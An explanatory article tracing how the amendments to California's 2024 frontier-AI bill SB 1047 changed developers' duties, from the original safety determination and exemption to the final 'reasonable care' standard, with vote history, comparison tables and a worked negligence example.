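# How amendments changed what California's SB 1047 would have required of AI developers in 2024

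## The bill and its twelve texts

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the largest and most expensive AI models. It would have required companies that train such models to write a safety plan before training, assess the risk of catastrophe before release, and withhold any model whose risk remained unreasonable. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. The Legislature amended it ten times and passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

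*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, reports Wiener's argument that joint action by the White House and Congress was in doubt and that California should set basic precautions itself. The analysis also notes that the duties resembled promises the industry had already made. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, told the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. The bill would have let the state sue over breaches of similar duties. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, answered that the threats were imaginary and that developers would have to guard against every conceivable misuse by strangers.

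Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern, also Democrats, were coauthors. In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside organisation that proposes or promotes it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Their interests differed. The first belongs to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Economic Security California Action worried about market concentration, which helps explain why a safety bill also contained rules on transparent pricing and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

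### The basic terms

The duties fell mainly on the developer of a *covered model*. The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), or one likely to match such a model on common benchmarks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that amount.

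The 5 June print dropped the benchmark test and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud rates. Under the benchmark test, a model would still have been covered if its developer had found a cheaper way to reach the same ability, whereas under the cost test, falling prices would take models out of the bill. The compute and cost thresholds coincide at 10^26 operations when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations; at half that price, a training run needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The Assembly committee's staff noticed the problem. The committee's June amendments let a state office adjust the compute threshold from 2027 but not the dollar figure, so the Legislature might have had to act again if 10^26 models became both cheap and dangerous.

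Someone could also create a new covered model by *fine-tuning* an existing one (training it further on additional data), if the extra training was large enough. A smaller amount of fine-tuning produced a *covered model derivative*, a class that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

*Critical harm* marks the kind of damage the bill was about. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists four kinds:

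- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The prints before 20 June instead used the term "hazardous capability", which meant that a model could be used to bring about such a harm and that doing so would be significantly harder without such a model. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, found the $500 million figure "remarkably high" and hard to assess in preliminary testing.

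The enrolled text required the developer to have a written plan, the *safety and security protocol*, before training began. The protocol had to set out the developer's protections, the conditions for a full shutdown, and the testing procedure, including how the tests dealt with later modifications of the model. A full shutdown means stopping the training and operation of the model and of every derivative the developer controls. The protocol also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it.

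Until August, the bill would have required the developer to send this plan to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. The Division would also have reviewed annual compliance certifications, published anonymised reports of safety incidents, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

The Attorney General could ask a court for a *civil penalty*, a sum that a violator pays to the state without a criminal conviction. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version of the bill capped the penalty at 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The other remedy was an *injunction*, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In the March version, the order could go as far as requiring deletion of the model and its weights, the numerical parameters that training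 adjusts.

### How the text changed

A California bill goes through policy committees, then an Appropriations Committee that looks at its cost to the state, then a floor vote, and afterwards through the same stages in the other house. The author can amend it ahead of a committee hearing. A committee can make its approval depend on changes, in which case it votes "do pass as amended". On the floor, members can still amend the bill at third reading, the last stage before the vote. After each round the state prints the whole bill again, with deletions struck through and additions in italics. (Plain-text copies lose these marks and run the old and new words together.)

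The action history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) shows four rounds of author's amendments, five of committee amendments and one of Assembly floor amendments. With the introduced and enrolled texts, this makes twelve prints, and LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also lists twelve. The prints are numbered in descending order at the foot of the page, with 99 on the introduced text, 96 on the 16 April print (California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024)) and 88 on the enrolled text.

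The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments on 15 August, but the amended text was not published until 19 August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, summarised the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and wrote that the official text would follow within days. Articles published between those dates, such as the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), therefore discuss changes that first appear in the 19 August print, although the latest official text at the time was the 3 July version.

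| Print (2024) | Origin | Main change to developers' duties |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced | Sets the original duties: safety determination, protocol, shutdown capability, annual certification, incident reports |
| 20 March | Author | Appears to add protection for good-faith errors in the safety determination |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | No new duty; removes the words "in 2024" from the compute threshold |
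| 16 April | Author | Renames the safety determination a "limited duty exemption" |
| 30 April | Author | Uncertain; see the spring changes below |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | Uncertain; see the spring changes below |
| 5 June | Author | Adds the $100 million test; changes the exemption standard to "reasonable assurance" |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | Abolishes the exemption; bars release at unreasonable risk; makes outside audits mandatory from 2028 |
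| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Appears to extend whistleblower duties to contractors |
| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Moves to "reasonable care"; ends sworn certification; limits penalties before harm; sets a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
| 22 August | Assembly floor | Uncertain; fixes the final wording |
| 3 September | Enrolled | None |

The spring prints mostly adjusted definitions, though one change lightened a duty. In March, the bill would have required developers to follow government guidance, industry practice, any practice that academic or nonprofit experts generally recognised, and the standards of standard-setting bodies. Trade associations called this unworkable, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's own staff thought the language arguably too vague. By 16 May, the definition no longer included the academic, nonprofit and standard-setting sources.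 Another change, also made by that date, added work by requiring the protocol to explain how testing dealt with the chance that a model could be used to modify itself or build another covered model with hazardous capabilities. Either change could have first appeared in the 16 May print, the 30 April print or an earlier April print.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) made larger changes, including the cost test and a narrower shutdown duty. In the February version, a full shutdown covered copies on computers in the possession of any "person". The June version covered only computers that the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster held or controlled. This answered a complaint from open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and cannot switch off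 a stranger's copy.

Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection restructured the bill. Its staff had found that, under the 5 June print, a developer could train a model, copy it unchanged to other hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt "derivative". The 20 June print made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. The staff also doubted the rule that a developer must "refrain" from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk, because that word arguably required only an effort, so the new print said "shall not" instead. Both changes made the bill stricter. So did the end of the exemption, because every developer of a covered model now had to carry out the risk assessments.

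Wiener had promised that committee that he would work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to rework enforcement and expand whistleblower protections. The Judiciary Committee's amendments produced the 3 July version. The June summary of the whistleblower rules mentions only developers, but in August Calvin described the existing text as requiring contractors to run their own internal whistleblowing programs. The 3 July version is the only one between those dates, which suggests that it added the requirement.

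By "the amended bill", most people mean the 19 August print. Apart from the changes in the table, it removed the Frontier Model Division and gave the division's main remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. It also dropped the rule that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices, and it required developers to publish redacted versions of their protocols.

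It is harder to say how this print differs from that of 22 August. The enrolled text contains several provisions that appear in neither the 20 June print nor Calvin's list. It moves the start of outside audits from 2028 to 2026, and it requires a developer shutting down a model to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. According to an undated earlier digest on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page, the Labor Commissioner could sue as well as the Attorney General, but the enrolled digest names only the Attorney General. Each of these changes could have been made on 3 July, 19 August or 22 August, so none can safely be credited to the floor amendments alone.

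### The votes

The Senate passed the 16 May print of the bill 32–1 on 21 May. That print still had the exemption and the benchmark test and had no cost threshold. The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, five prints later. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it accepted the changes 30–9 on 29 August. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though many of the August changes were meant to meet industry objections. The reason isn't clear from the totals, but by then the bill had become a national controversy with well-known figures on both sides, as Ghaffary reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (2024).

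The bill reached the governor on 9 September. He had until the end of the month to decide, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), and he vetoed it on 29 September, a day before the deadline. The last entry in the BillSponsor history, from the same day, lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

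## Proving a model safe before training it

Under the California Legislature's February text, a developer's first duty was to determine, before training a covered model, whether it could make a *positive safety determination*. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and account for what other people might do to the model after training.

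The bill would exempt developers from most of its requirements if they could find a model safe before training it, though they would still have to report safety incidents and periodically re-examine their safeguards. Developers that could not make this finding would have to meet nine further requirements, the last of which could stop the training altogether. Developers would make the finding themselves, without needing state approval, and send their reasons to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury.

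### Hazardous capability

The harms that defined *hazardous capability* resembled the later list of critical harms. One difference is that $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own counted if the conduct would have violated any part of California's Penal Code, however minor the crime.

Under the bill's definition, a hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. The bill's list of modifications included further training, access to new tools or data, combination with other software, and the removal of safeguards. If a model refused every question about nerve agents, but a specialist could train the refusals away and then get useful answers, the model would have had a hazardous capability. Refusals and filters therefore did little to help a developer make the determination.

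A developer had to judge whether a harm would be significantly harder to cause in a world with no covered models at all, so it could not argue that a rival's covered model already gave criminals the same help. By 5 June, the comparison was instead with a world that lacked only non-exempt covered models. Help that people could get from exempt models therefore no longer counted against a new model. The change also made the definitions circular, because a model's exemption depended on its having no hazardous capability, and what counted as one now depended on which models were exempt.

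### Two shortcuts

A developer did not always have to analyse the dangers directly. It could make the determination if its model "will have lower performance" on all the relevant benchmarks than one of the following:

- a model outside the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities";
- another model that already had a positive safety determination.

Because training had not started, the comparison rested on a forecast of the new model's scores. Neither shortcut was much use to a company trying to build the strongest model in the world, since it would have no stronger model for comparison. The first suited a model that used a lot of computing power but would do poorly on general tests. The second would mostly have helped companies that came later, because once the leader had tested its model and made the determination, a competitor planning a weaker one could have relied on that finding.

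Both shortcuts were weak because a model can score lower than another on common benchmarks and still contain more information about viruses. The 16 April print added the condition that the new model must not have greater general capability than the comparison model. This reduced the problem, but the bill still did not require developers to compare the models' dangerous skills.

The 5 June print removed the benchmarks from the definition of a covered model, but the shortcut still referred to that definition for its list of relevant benchmarks. The Frontier Model Division was supposed to issue guidance on benchmarks for the exemption by July 2026, so until then developers might not have known which tests to use.

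### When the determination was wrong

Under the February text, a determination was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. In that case, all the duties still applied.

The definition of "foreseeable" was strict. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release, or if the federal AI Safety Institute, the Division, or a standards or testing body that either of them cited had done so. A court would therefore judge a decision made before training by what others had learned months later. The text did not require the other developer to have published its discovery, so in principle a company could have been at fault for missing a risk that only a competitor knew about.

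The 20 March text softened this with a rule on good-faith errors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, a developer that had made an honest mistake would count as compliant if it reported the mistake to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The rule gave developers a reason to test a finished model quickly, because it did not cover mistakes discovered after those 30 days.

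It was unclear how this fitted with the older rule on unreasonable determinations, since a developer can be both honest and unreasonable. The 16 April version of the bill clarified that a determination resulting from a good-faith error was not unreasonable if the developer properly reported the error.

### The duties of everyone else

A developer that could not exclude a hazardous capability had to do the following before it started training:

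- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers with large resources;
- have the capability to carry out a full shutdown promptly;
- implement all "covered guidance";
- write a safety and security protocol, make sure that staff followed it, give the Division a copy, review it every year and send in any changes within ten business days;
- refrain from starting training while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

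The bill required the protocol to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from that capability. The bill therefore allowed a company to knowingly train a dangerous model if it could contain the danger. This made refusals and access controls very important to the protocol, although they hardly affected the safety determination.

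After training, the developer had to test the model and reassess whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could, it no longer had to meet the full set of duties. If not, it had to add safeguards before release, and the bill barred release while an unreasonable risk remained.

Probably the most open-ended of these requirements was covered guidance, the bill's term for a mix of official guidance, industry practice and outside expert standards that trade associations called unworkable. The official guidance came from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Industry practice included the precautions and tests used by developers of comparable models. Developers had to *implement* all of it, so if one company adopted an expensive new test, the others arguably had to adopt it too. The Division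 could also have used its guidance to make developers' duties more specific and add criteria for the protocol, which would have given a new state office something close to rulemaking power.

### What changed in April

The 16 April amendments changed February's "shall" to "may", so a developer no longer had to determine whether it could make the finding. They also renamed the finding the *limited duty exemption*, which described its effect better. The full duties became the default, and a developer could choose whether to seek an exemption. The test for the finding stayed the same, as did the duty to test the finished model.

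The same print dropped academic, nonprofit and standard-setting sources from covered guidance and limited the rest to guidance and practices relevant to managing the safety risks of potentially hazardous models. Developers still had to implement everything on the shorter list. They also had a general duty, absent from the February text, to take other "reasonably necessary" measures in light of applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and standard-setting organisations, so standard-setting bodies still had a role. The April narrowing therefore made the requirement clearer but lightened it less than the shorter definition suggests.

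### The objection that a model must exist before anyone can test it

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing on behalf of a group of trade associations, argued that developers could not meet the exemption's requirements. A company has to train a model to test it, but according to the Chamber, the bill did not let the company train until it had decided whether the model was exempt. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models at all. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the argument in its June analysis.

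The first part of the argument is right, since nobody can test a model that does not exist, and a forecast is a weak basis for ruling out a capability that might surprise even the model's developers. The second part misreads the bill. Even in February, a developer had to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and it could answer "no" and still train the model under the full duties. The Chamber's wording matches the 5 June print, by which time the determination had been optional for seven weeks.

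The Chamber would have had a better case against the bar on starting training. Developers without an exemption would have had to judge a model's risk before training it. But the question was whether an *unreasonable* risk remained. A developer could have answered it by pointing to its security, its plans for testing during training and its ability to shut the model down, without proving that the model would be harmless.

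The sponsors' letters quoted in the committee's analysis don't address this point. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund warned about leaving powerful systems without guardrails. Encode Justice emphasised that the bill would affect few models, since those covered would cost at least $100 million and none was yet public. Wiener's amendments come closer to addressing it. Under the 5 June print, a developer claiming the exemption no longer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. It instead had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one and would not come close, and the print specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

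### June: the exemption and the training bar disappear

The Assembly committee's staff agreed with the Chamber that asking for an assessment before the model existed was confusing, but they did not conclude that developers should have fewer duties. In their view, the bill assumed that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power were inherently risky, so letting companies certify that some of those models were exempt made little sense. The committee removed the exemption, and the amended text appeared on 20 June.

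The new text moved the assessment later, to when a developer could actually carry it out. Before using or releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm. The security measures, shutdown capability and protocol still had to be in place before training, and according to the digest of the enrolled text, duties of this kind were still in the bill in September. Developers therefore still had to make some predictions, because the protocol had to give reasonable assurance that following it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But this was a judgment about the developer's process, which the company could revise as it learned more.

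The 20 June print also dropped the express bar on starting training. The bar appears in the February, March and April versions, and the committee's marked-up amendments strike it from the 5 June text. The online copy of the 3 July print still contains the passages removed from the 20 June version, and the bar is not among them, so it must have been removed before 3 July.

The committee replaced the bar on starting training with a duty to take "other reasonable measures" to keep models from posing unreasonable risks. The staff explained the main amendments but did not mention this deletion. Without the bar, the Attorney General would have had to argue that the protocol or the other measures were inadequate, and could no longer have argued simply that the company should not have started training. The loss may have looked minor because the bar used "refrain", the same weak verb that the committee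 replaced in the rule on release, and because a developer that could not write an adequate protocol still had no lawful way to begin training.

The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, which removed the condition that the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The staff gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Its developer might have escaped the old definition because a person could easily stab people without the model. The new text excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible. The staff admitted that this exclusion was imperfect, partly because the public information might have come from another advanced model. The 3 July print addressed this by requiring the information to be accessible from sources other than a covered model. It also excluded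 harms from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause them.

The amendments also removed the duty to implement all covered guidance, instead requiring developers to "consider" applicable guidance from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations. The 3 July print still required the Division to issue guidance that included more specific requirements under the developers' duties, but a developer could have rejected that guidance after considering it without breaching the duty to consider it. The state could still have used the guidance as evidence that a company's safeguards were unreasonable, but it could no longer have treated every departure as a violation in itself.

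| | 7 February | 16 April | 5 June | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety finding before training | Developer must determine whether it can make one | Optional | Optional | Abolished |
| Test for escaping the full duties | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | Same | "Reasonable assurance" that there is none | No escape |
| Good-faith errors in the finding | No protection | Protected if reported in time (since 20 March) | Same | Rule removed with the exemption |
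| Training at unreasonable risk | Barred without a safety finding | Barred without an exemption | Same | No express bar |
| Guidance | Implement all, from a broad list | Implement all, from a shorter list | Same | Consider |

### Stricter for some developers, easier for others

The June amendments made the bill stricter for developers of fairly harmless covered models. Under the February text, a company that spent $150 million on computing power for a model, tested it thoroughly and found nothing dangerous would have been released from the protocol and the annual certifications. Under the June text, it would have had to keep up both for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use.

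The amendments mostly made things easier for the developer of a potentially dangerous model. Such a company would probably never have qualified for the exemption, so losing it made no difference. The amendments also removed the express bar on training and the duty to follow every piece of covered guidance. The February version required the developer's protocol to identify tests that could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and with outside experts trying to elicit the capability. The June version instead required the tests to give reasonable assurance that the model and its derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk, so a model with a hazardous capability could still pass if good safeguards made the harm unlikely enough. The developer still had to assess the risks of later modifications, but the text no longer included the margin for safety or the outside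 experts.

This change eased the requirement less than a comparison of the two phrases suggests. The February version already used "unreasonable risk" as the test for starting training and for release, for any developer without a positive safety determination. Developers had to meet the much harder test of excluding a hazardous capability only if they wanted to be exempt from the full duties, and a company that failed it could still train and release its model. When the committee removed the exemption, the easier test applied to every developer.

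It is uncertain how many companies the change would have affected, because no model had reached the threshold in June 2024. The first covered models would have been larger than any before them, and their developers would have had trouble using either shortcut. The exemption would have mattered more later, once models of that size were common and companies could compare new ones with models they had already tested. By then the $100 million cost test might have excluded many of the same models based on their training cost, regardless of whether anyone had found them safe.

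## From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

After June, every developer of a covered model needed a safety and security protocol, and the bill's force depended largely on the standard that protocol had to meet. Until August, it had to provide *reasonable assurance* that the developer would not produce an unreasonably risky model. The August amendments replaced this with *reasonable care*, the ordinary standard of negligence law. Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, said the reason was that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

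The change to "reasonable care" may have been a serious retreat or little more than a rewording. Or the new duty may only have repeated one that companies already had under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

### The two texts compared

The 3 July version of the bill required a protocol that, if followed, "provides reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a covered model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), instead required the protocol to specify measures that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model.

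Both versions aimed to prevent developers from producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The July version required a protocol that provided reasonable assurance that this would not happen, while the enrolled version required developers to take reasonable care to prevent it. A protocol could therefore arguably meet the later standard while leaving real doubt about whether the model posed such a risk, if a careful developer could not have done better.

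The testing clause changed more. The July version required the developer to identify, before training, "specific tests and test results" that would be sufficient for reasonable assurance about the model and its derivatives. This amounted to setting a pass mark. A developer might have written, for example, that the model would be safe enough if biology students who used it did no better at planning a dangerous experiment than students with only a search engine. The enrolled text required only a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the risk was unreasonable, so the developer no longer had to state in advance which results would be good enough.

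Calvin's explanation was that testing can be iterative and that a company may not be able to specify its tests before training. The enrolled text would instead have required the developer to record, before release, the tests and results it had used, with enough information for outsiders to repeat the procedure. This record is useful evidence, but it doesn't commit the developer to anything beforehand. Under the July text, a company with a disappointing result could still have rewritten its protocol to lower the pass mark, but it would have had to send the new version to the Frontier Model Division.

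The enrolled clause also allowed the testing procedure to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". A company could consider its filters and refusals when it evaluated the risk, but it still had to explain how its procedure dealt with the removal of those safeguards.

According to Calvin, the amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. The July text used "reasonable assurance" in only two duties, both about the protocol. The enrolled text used "reasonable care" in five, so the amendments also added it to three duties that had never mentioned assurance.

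| Duty | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the protocol | Reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | Measures that satisfy a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing one |
| Testing described in the protocol | Specific tests, with results sufficient for reasonable assurance | A procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk |
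| Other precautions before training | Implement other reasonable measures | Take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures |
| Safeguards before release | Implement reasonable safeguards | Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards |
| Making harms traceable to the model | Ensure this as far as reasonably possible | Take reasonable care to ensure this as far as reasonably possible |

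The last three changes could have decided some cases. Suppose a company chooses a sensible filter and checks it properly, but a software fault then turns the filter off. Under the July text, the state could have argued that the company had not implemented the safeguard. Under the enrolled text, the state would also have had to show that the company had been careless.

Even if the company had taken reasonable care, it might still have violated another clause. Both texts required developers to "ensure" that they implemented the protocol as written and to have the capability for a full shutdown, and neither requirement was limited to reasonable care. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk also kept its own test.

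### What "reasonable assurance" meant

The phrase is common in auditing. An auditor who examines a company's accounts aims for reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement, which means a high level of confidence but not an absolute one. The auditor gets there by gathering evidence until the remaining chance of a wrong opinion is acceptably low. (A less thorough review gives only "limited assurance".)

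Federal regulators also use the term "reasonable assurance." Before licensing a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find reasonable assurance that the reactor can operate without endangering public health and safety. The Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to have accounting controls that provide "reasonable assurances" about their transactions, and defines these as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs.

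In auditing and nuclear licensing, "reasonable assurance" suggests a fairly high level of confidence, based on evidence that someone outside the company has examined. The securities definition is closer to negligence law because it depends on what a prudent person would accept. SB 1047 did not refer to any of these uses, so a California court would have had to decide how closely to follow them.

The bill's definition, unchanged since the 5 June print, provided only that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This would have protected developers from the argument that any missed danger proved a breach. But it set only an upper limit on the confidence required, so a court could not have told from it whether a developer needed to be 99 percent confident or whether 80 percent would be enough.

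The bill also required the developer's own protocol to provide the assurance, whereas in an audit an outsider gives assurance about a company's accounts. Independent auditors would not have started checking compliance until 2028.

### Reasonable care under Civil Code section 1714

The enrolled text did not define reasonable care. Calvin described it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation and called it the most common standard in tort liability. California's general rule is in section 1714 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872. People are responsible under that rule, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, for injuries they cause by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves, except to the extent that the injured person was also at fault.

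"Ordinary care" and "reasonable care" mean the same thing here. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. The test is objective, so a company can't defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed its testing was adequate if a reasonable company in its position would have known better.

The amount of care depends on the danger. In a 1947 case, the federal judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, in which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

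B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $2 million and has a 1 in 200 chance of preventing $500 million of damage. The expected benefit is $2.5 million, so the company should do the testing. Juries rarely have numbers like these. But the formula shows why reasonable care need not be a low standard for a bill about mass casualties, since even a small probability can justify expensive precautions when the loss is large enough.

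THE Journal's trade press article *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called reasonable care a "well-established common law standard" and included adherence to NIST safety standards among its elements. But the enrolled bill only required developers to consider NIST's guidance, and did not list following it among the factors for judging reasonable care.

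The standard was familiar but still imprecise. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had pointed out that reasonableness was common in tort law but appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret the bill. They wanted concrete benchmarks to guide developers and help prosecutors hold developers to them. The August amendments added reasonableness to more clauses and removed the pass mark, which was one of the bill's more concrete benchmarks. They partly made up for this by adding a list of factors for courts.

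### The four factors and the jury instructions

Under the enrolled text, four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
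- the quality and rigor of its work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks of critical harm.

Because these considerations were "relevant" but "not conclusive," a court could not have ignored them, but none would have automatically decided the case. A developer could have lost despite having a better protocol than its rivals, or won with a worse one. A court could also have considered factors the list left out, such as the cost of precautions, the usefulness of the model and the limits of existing science.

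The factors developed from an earlier plan for jury instructions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the March version of the bill would have required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by individuals injured by an AI model's hazardous capability. The Division would have sent them to the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts.

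By 5 June, the Division's instructions covered actions involving violations of the bill's main duties, and the bill listed five factors for the Division to consider. This text appears in the June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The 3 July print replaced the five factors with a new list of four. The enrolled text removed the Division and its instructions but moved most of their substance into the bill's enforcement section.

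| Enrolled factor | 5 June list | 3 July list |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the protocol | Its rigor and detail, and the quality of its safeguards and testing | Its rigor and quality |
| Faithful implementation | Whether the developer complied with it, and whether full compliance might have avoided the harm | Covered only by a general reference to all the actions the bill required |
| Comparison with other developers | Comparison with comparable developers | Comparison with similarly situated developers |
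| Investigation and management of risks | Whether the developer investigated, documented and accurately measured risks, as far as the state of the art allowed | Rigor and quality of its work on hazardous capabilities and their risks |

The July list also covered how the instructions should incorporate the Division's regulations, which no longer made sense once there was no Division.

Moving the factors from proposed jury instructions into the bill itself gave them more legal force. The Judicial Council could have declined to adopt the Division's instructions, which would have left the factors with no direct effect on a trial. In the enrolled text, they would have applied to every case about reasonable care under the bill's main duties. That text also omitted the June version's question of whether compliance might have avoided the harm, which makes sense after an injury but is hard to apply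 when the state sues before one has happened.

The August amendments changed the standard, but the comparison with other developers was already in the June and July lists, when the protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance. Even then, the drafters expected juries to look at much of the same evidence they would examine in a negligence case.

### One case under both standards

Suppose a company tests whether a covered model will help with biological weapons, using the same methods as its main competitors. It uses the same sets of questions and pays outside biologists to spend two weeks trying to get dangerous answers. The model passes, and the company releases it. Three months later, a researcher prompts it in a different way and gets working instructions for making a pathogen that could cause mass casualties.

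Under the July text, the state would have asked how much the passed test actually showed. Suppose that before testing there was a 10 percent chance that the model had the dangerous capability, and that the test detects the capability half the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model which passes is nevertheless dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5.3 percent.

If the test instead detects the capability 95 percent of the time, the remaining chance is about 0.6 percent. That chance depends only on how good the test is and how likely the danger was to begin with. Evidence that every other company used the same test would therefore not have shown that the protocol provided reasonable assurance, although it might have persuaded a court that experts trusted the test.

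The company could have replied that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty and that its other safeguards made the overall risk acceptable. The chance of a catastrophe would also have been lower than the 5 percent chance that the model had the capability, because someone would still have had to find the capability and use it. The bill gave no number for an unreasonable risk, so experts and the court would have had to judge whether this one was unreasonable.

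Under the enrolled text, the state would instead have asked what a reasonable developer would have done. The company's use of its competitors' methods would have been relevant under the third factor and probably its best evidence, but not conclusive. Negligence law traditionally treats industry custom the same way. In the 1932 case of the *T.J. Hooper*, the crews of two tugboats missed weather warnings because they had no working radios, and they lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not provide radios, but the appeals court found the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt new and available devices.

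The outcome then depends on what the company could have known:

- If nobody knew about the prompting method, the company would probably have complied with both standards. Neither required it to find a weakness that no expert could have anticipated.
- If another laboratory had published the method before the release, the company would probably have breached both. Its protocol would have relied on a test with a known hole, and a careful developer would have fixed it.
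- If everyone in the industry knew that the tests were unreliable but nobody had a better one, the two standards could lead to different results. The July text might have left the company without an adequate protocol unless it could reduce the risk in another way, for example by limiting who could use the model. Under the enrolled text, the company could argue that it had used the best test available.

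The old rule on foreseeable weaknesses would have decided the case of the published method for a developer claiming the exemption. The June amendments removed that rule, so under either later version of the bill the court would have had to decide what a developer should have known.

If no better test existed, the state could still have argued that a careful company with an unreliable test would delay the release or give access only to a few trusted users. The *T.J. Hooper* would have helped less with this argument, because that case involved radios the tug owner could have bought. Negligence is usually easier to prove when the plaintiff can point to a specific precaution that the defendant left out. It is harder to prove that a company should have waited when its competitors didn't wait either.

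### How large the change was

The case above suggests a real but limited difference between the two standards. The difference would have mattered most if the whole industry's best efforts were still not very good. That may have been fairly likely for the first covered models, since nobody had experience testing models of that size.

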